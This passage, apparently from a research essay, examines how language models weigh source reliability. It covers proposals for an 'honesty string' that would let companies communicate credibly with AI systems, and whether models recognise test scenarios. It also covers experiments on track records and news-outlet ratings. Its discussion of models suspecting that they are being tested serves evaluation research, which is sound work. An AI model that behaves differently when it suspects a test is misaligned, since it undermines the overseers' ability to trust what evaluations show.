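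The essay proposes an honesty string, a piece of text that a company would use only when everything it told the model was true. The company would block the string from ordinary users' prompts. It would also avoid deceiving AIs about deals, and compensate AIs that harmed their own interests by helping people.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns these ideas into rules for an imaginary company. Models would learn to recognize a pair of honesty tags that only designated staff could use, and an official would review every use each quarter. The company could put false statements between the tags only in a model's original training text, or when testing a model that had learned not to rely on the tags.

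Both proposals are meant to preserve behavioural experiments, which Redwood Research considers too valuable to give up. Neither would forbid telling a model about an imaginary dog or binder. But each such experiment gives future models another reason for doubt.

An honesty string could also improve the experiments. Redwood Research suggests that a company might let some users include the string if they agreed to have their requests checked for lies. Researchers could then give a model the same true description of a predictor with and without the string. If the predictor's stated accuracy affected the model more when the string was included, that would suggest that stated accuracy usually has a weak effect partly because the model doesn't believe it. This would work only if the model believed the company's policy was real, and Forethought acknowledges that a model might suspect the policy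 is itself part of a test.

These arguments concern what a well-informed model could reasonably think, and they don't show that current models recognize tests. Redwood Research expects models to realize that simple survey questions are hypothetical. It also mentions quick experiments in which Claude didn't consistently understand who could change its system prompt, which suggests that its awareness of its situation was limited. For trust experiments, it is more useful to know whether suspicion changes the answers, which researchers could test by giving models the same scenario labelled as real, labelled as fictional and unlabelled.

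### Judgment or association?

Even a well-controlled result leaves open whether the model evaluates a source or only associates certain words with credibility. Loru and colleagues raised this question in a study later titled *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*. Three models read the homepage text of 2,302 news outlets and labelled each outlet reliable or unreliable. The models labelled as unreliable 85% to 97% of the outlets that the rating service NewsGuard considers unreliable. They also mislabelled reliable outlets as unreliable more often when the outlets leaned right.

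The models also listed the words on each homepage that had determined their rating. For unreliable outlets, these often included "Trump", "Biden" and "deep state". The models may have learned which words tend to appear on unreliable sites, and may use those words instead of evaluating the site. Guan similarly suggests that models matched spiritual leaders with spiritual statements because the two often appear together in text.

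The news study can't settle the question, because its word lists are the models' own explanations, which may not be accurate. A homepage also rarely shows whether an outlet corrects its errors, so even a careful human reader would have to rely on its words and tone. A better test would change the political vocabulary while keeping the sourcing the same, and then do the reverse.

The opposing view is that a trust heuristic can be an association. A functional description, like the one Zhang and colleagues give, is only a claim that changing a cue changes a model's choices. That claim holds as long as the effect is stable and the experiment changes nothing but the cue.

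The functional view is better for these experiments, but the sceptics' question still matters because different kinds of association fail in different situations. Swapping two observers' records leaves nearly all the words in the prompt unchanged, so an association between certain words and credibility can't make a model reverse its choice every time, as GPT-6 Sol did. To do that, a model has to connect each record with the right observer and each observer with the right claim.

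One of Guan's results is more ambiguous. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered as a villager, the better forecaster's record counted for more on spiritual claims if he said that a river spirit guided him. Sonnet may have treated his record as relevant to those claims because of the spirit, or it may just have matched a spiritual speaker with a spiritual claim. Having the worse forecaster claim the spirit's guidance instead would help separate these explanations. If matching is responsible, he should become more convincing on spiritual claims despite his record. Guan didn't run this version with Sonnet as a villager.

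### Evidence for a specific heuristic

Both observers shown to GPT-6 Sol had eight past cases, so the one with the higher share of correct reports also had more correct reports and fewer mistakes. The model's perfect reversal therefore doesn't establish which of these it relied on. Guan's forecasters also had equally long records, so that experiment has the same limitation.

Records of different lengths would separate these rules.

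| Records | Highest share | Most successes | Fewest mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 8 or 40 of 80 | 7 of 8 | 40 of 80 | 7 of 8 |
| 7 of 8 or 76 of 80 | 76 of 80 | 76 of 80 | 7 of 8 |

The effect should also grow with the difference between the shares. If the shares are equal, a model that uses only the share should have no preference. A more careful reader would trust 70 of 80 slightly more than 7 of 8, because the longer record is better evidence.

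The preference should then persist when researchers reword the prompt, reorder the sources, or ask for probabilities instead of choices. It should also predict the model's answers in scenarios the researchers didn't use to identify it. In an open-weight model, they could look for the internal signal that carries the share and check whether changing that signal has the predicted effect.

If a model prefers reliable sources only under some conditions, any claim about that preference has to include those conditions. The evidence supports the claim that Qwen3.5-27B uses a track record when rating a single new forecast of the same kind. When choosing between two observers, it also uses their track records if the prompt states their scores, but it hardly uses them if it has to work out the scores without writing anything down.
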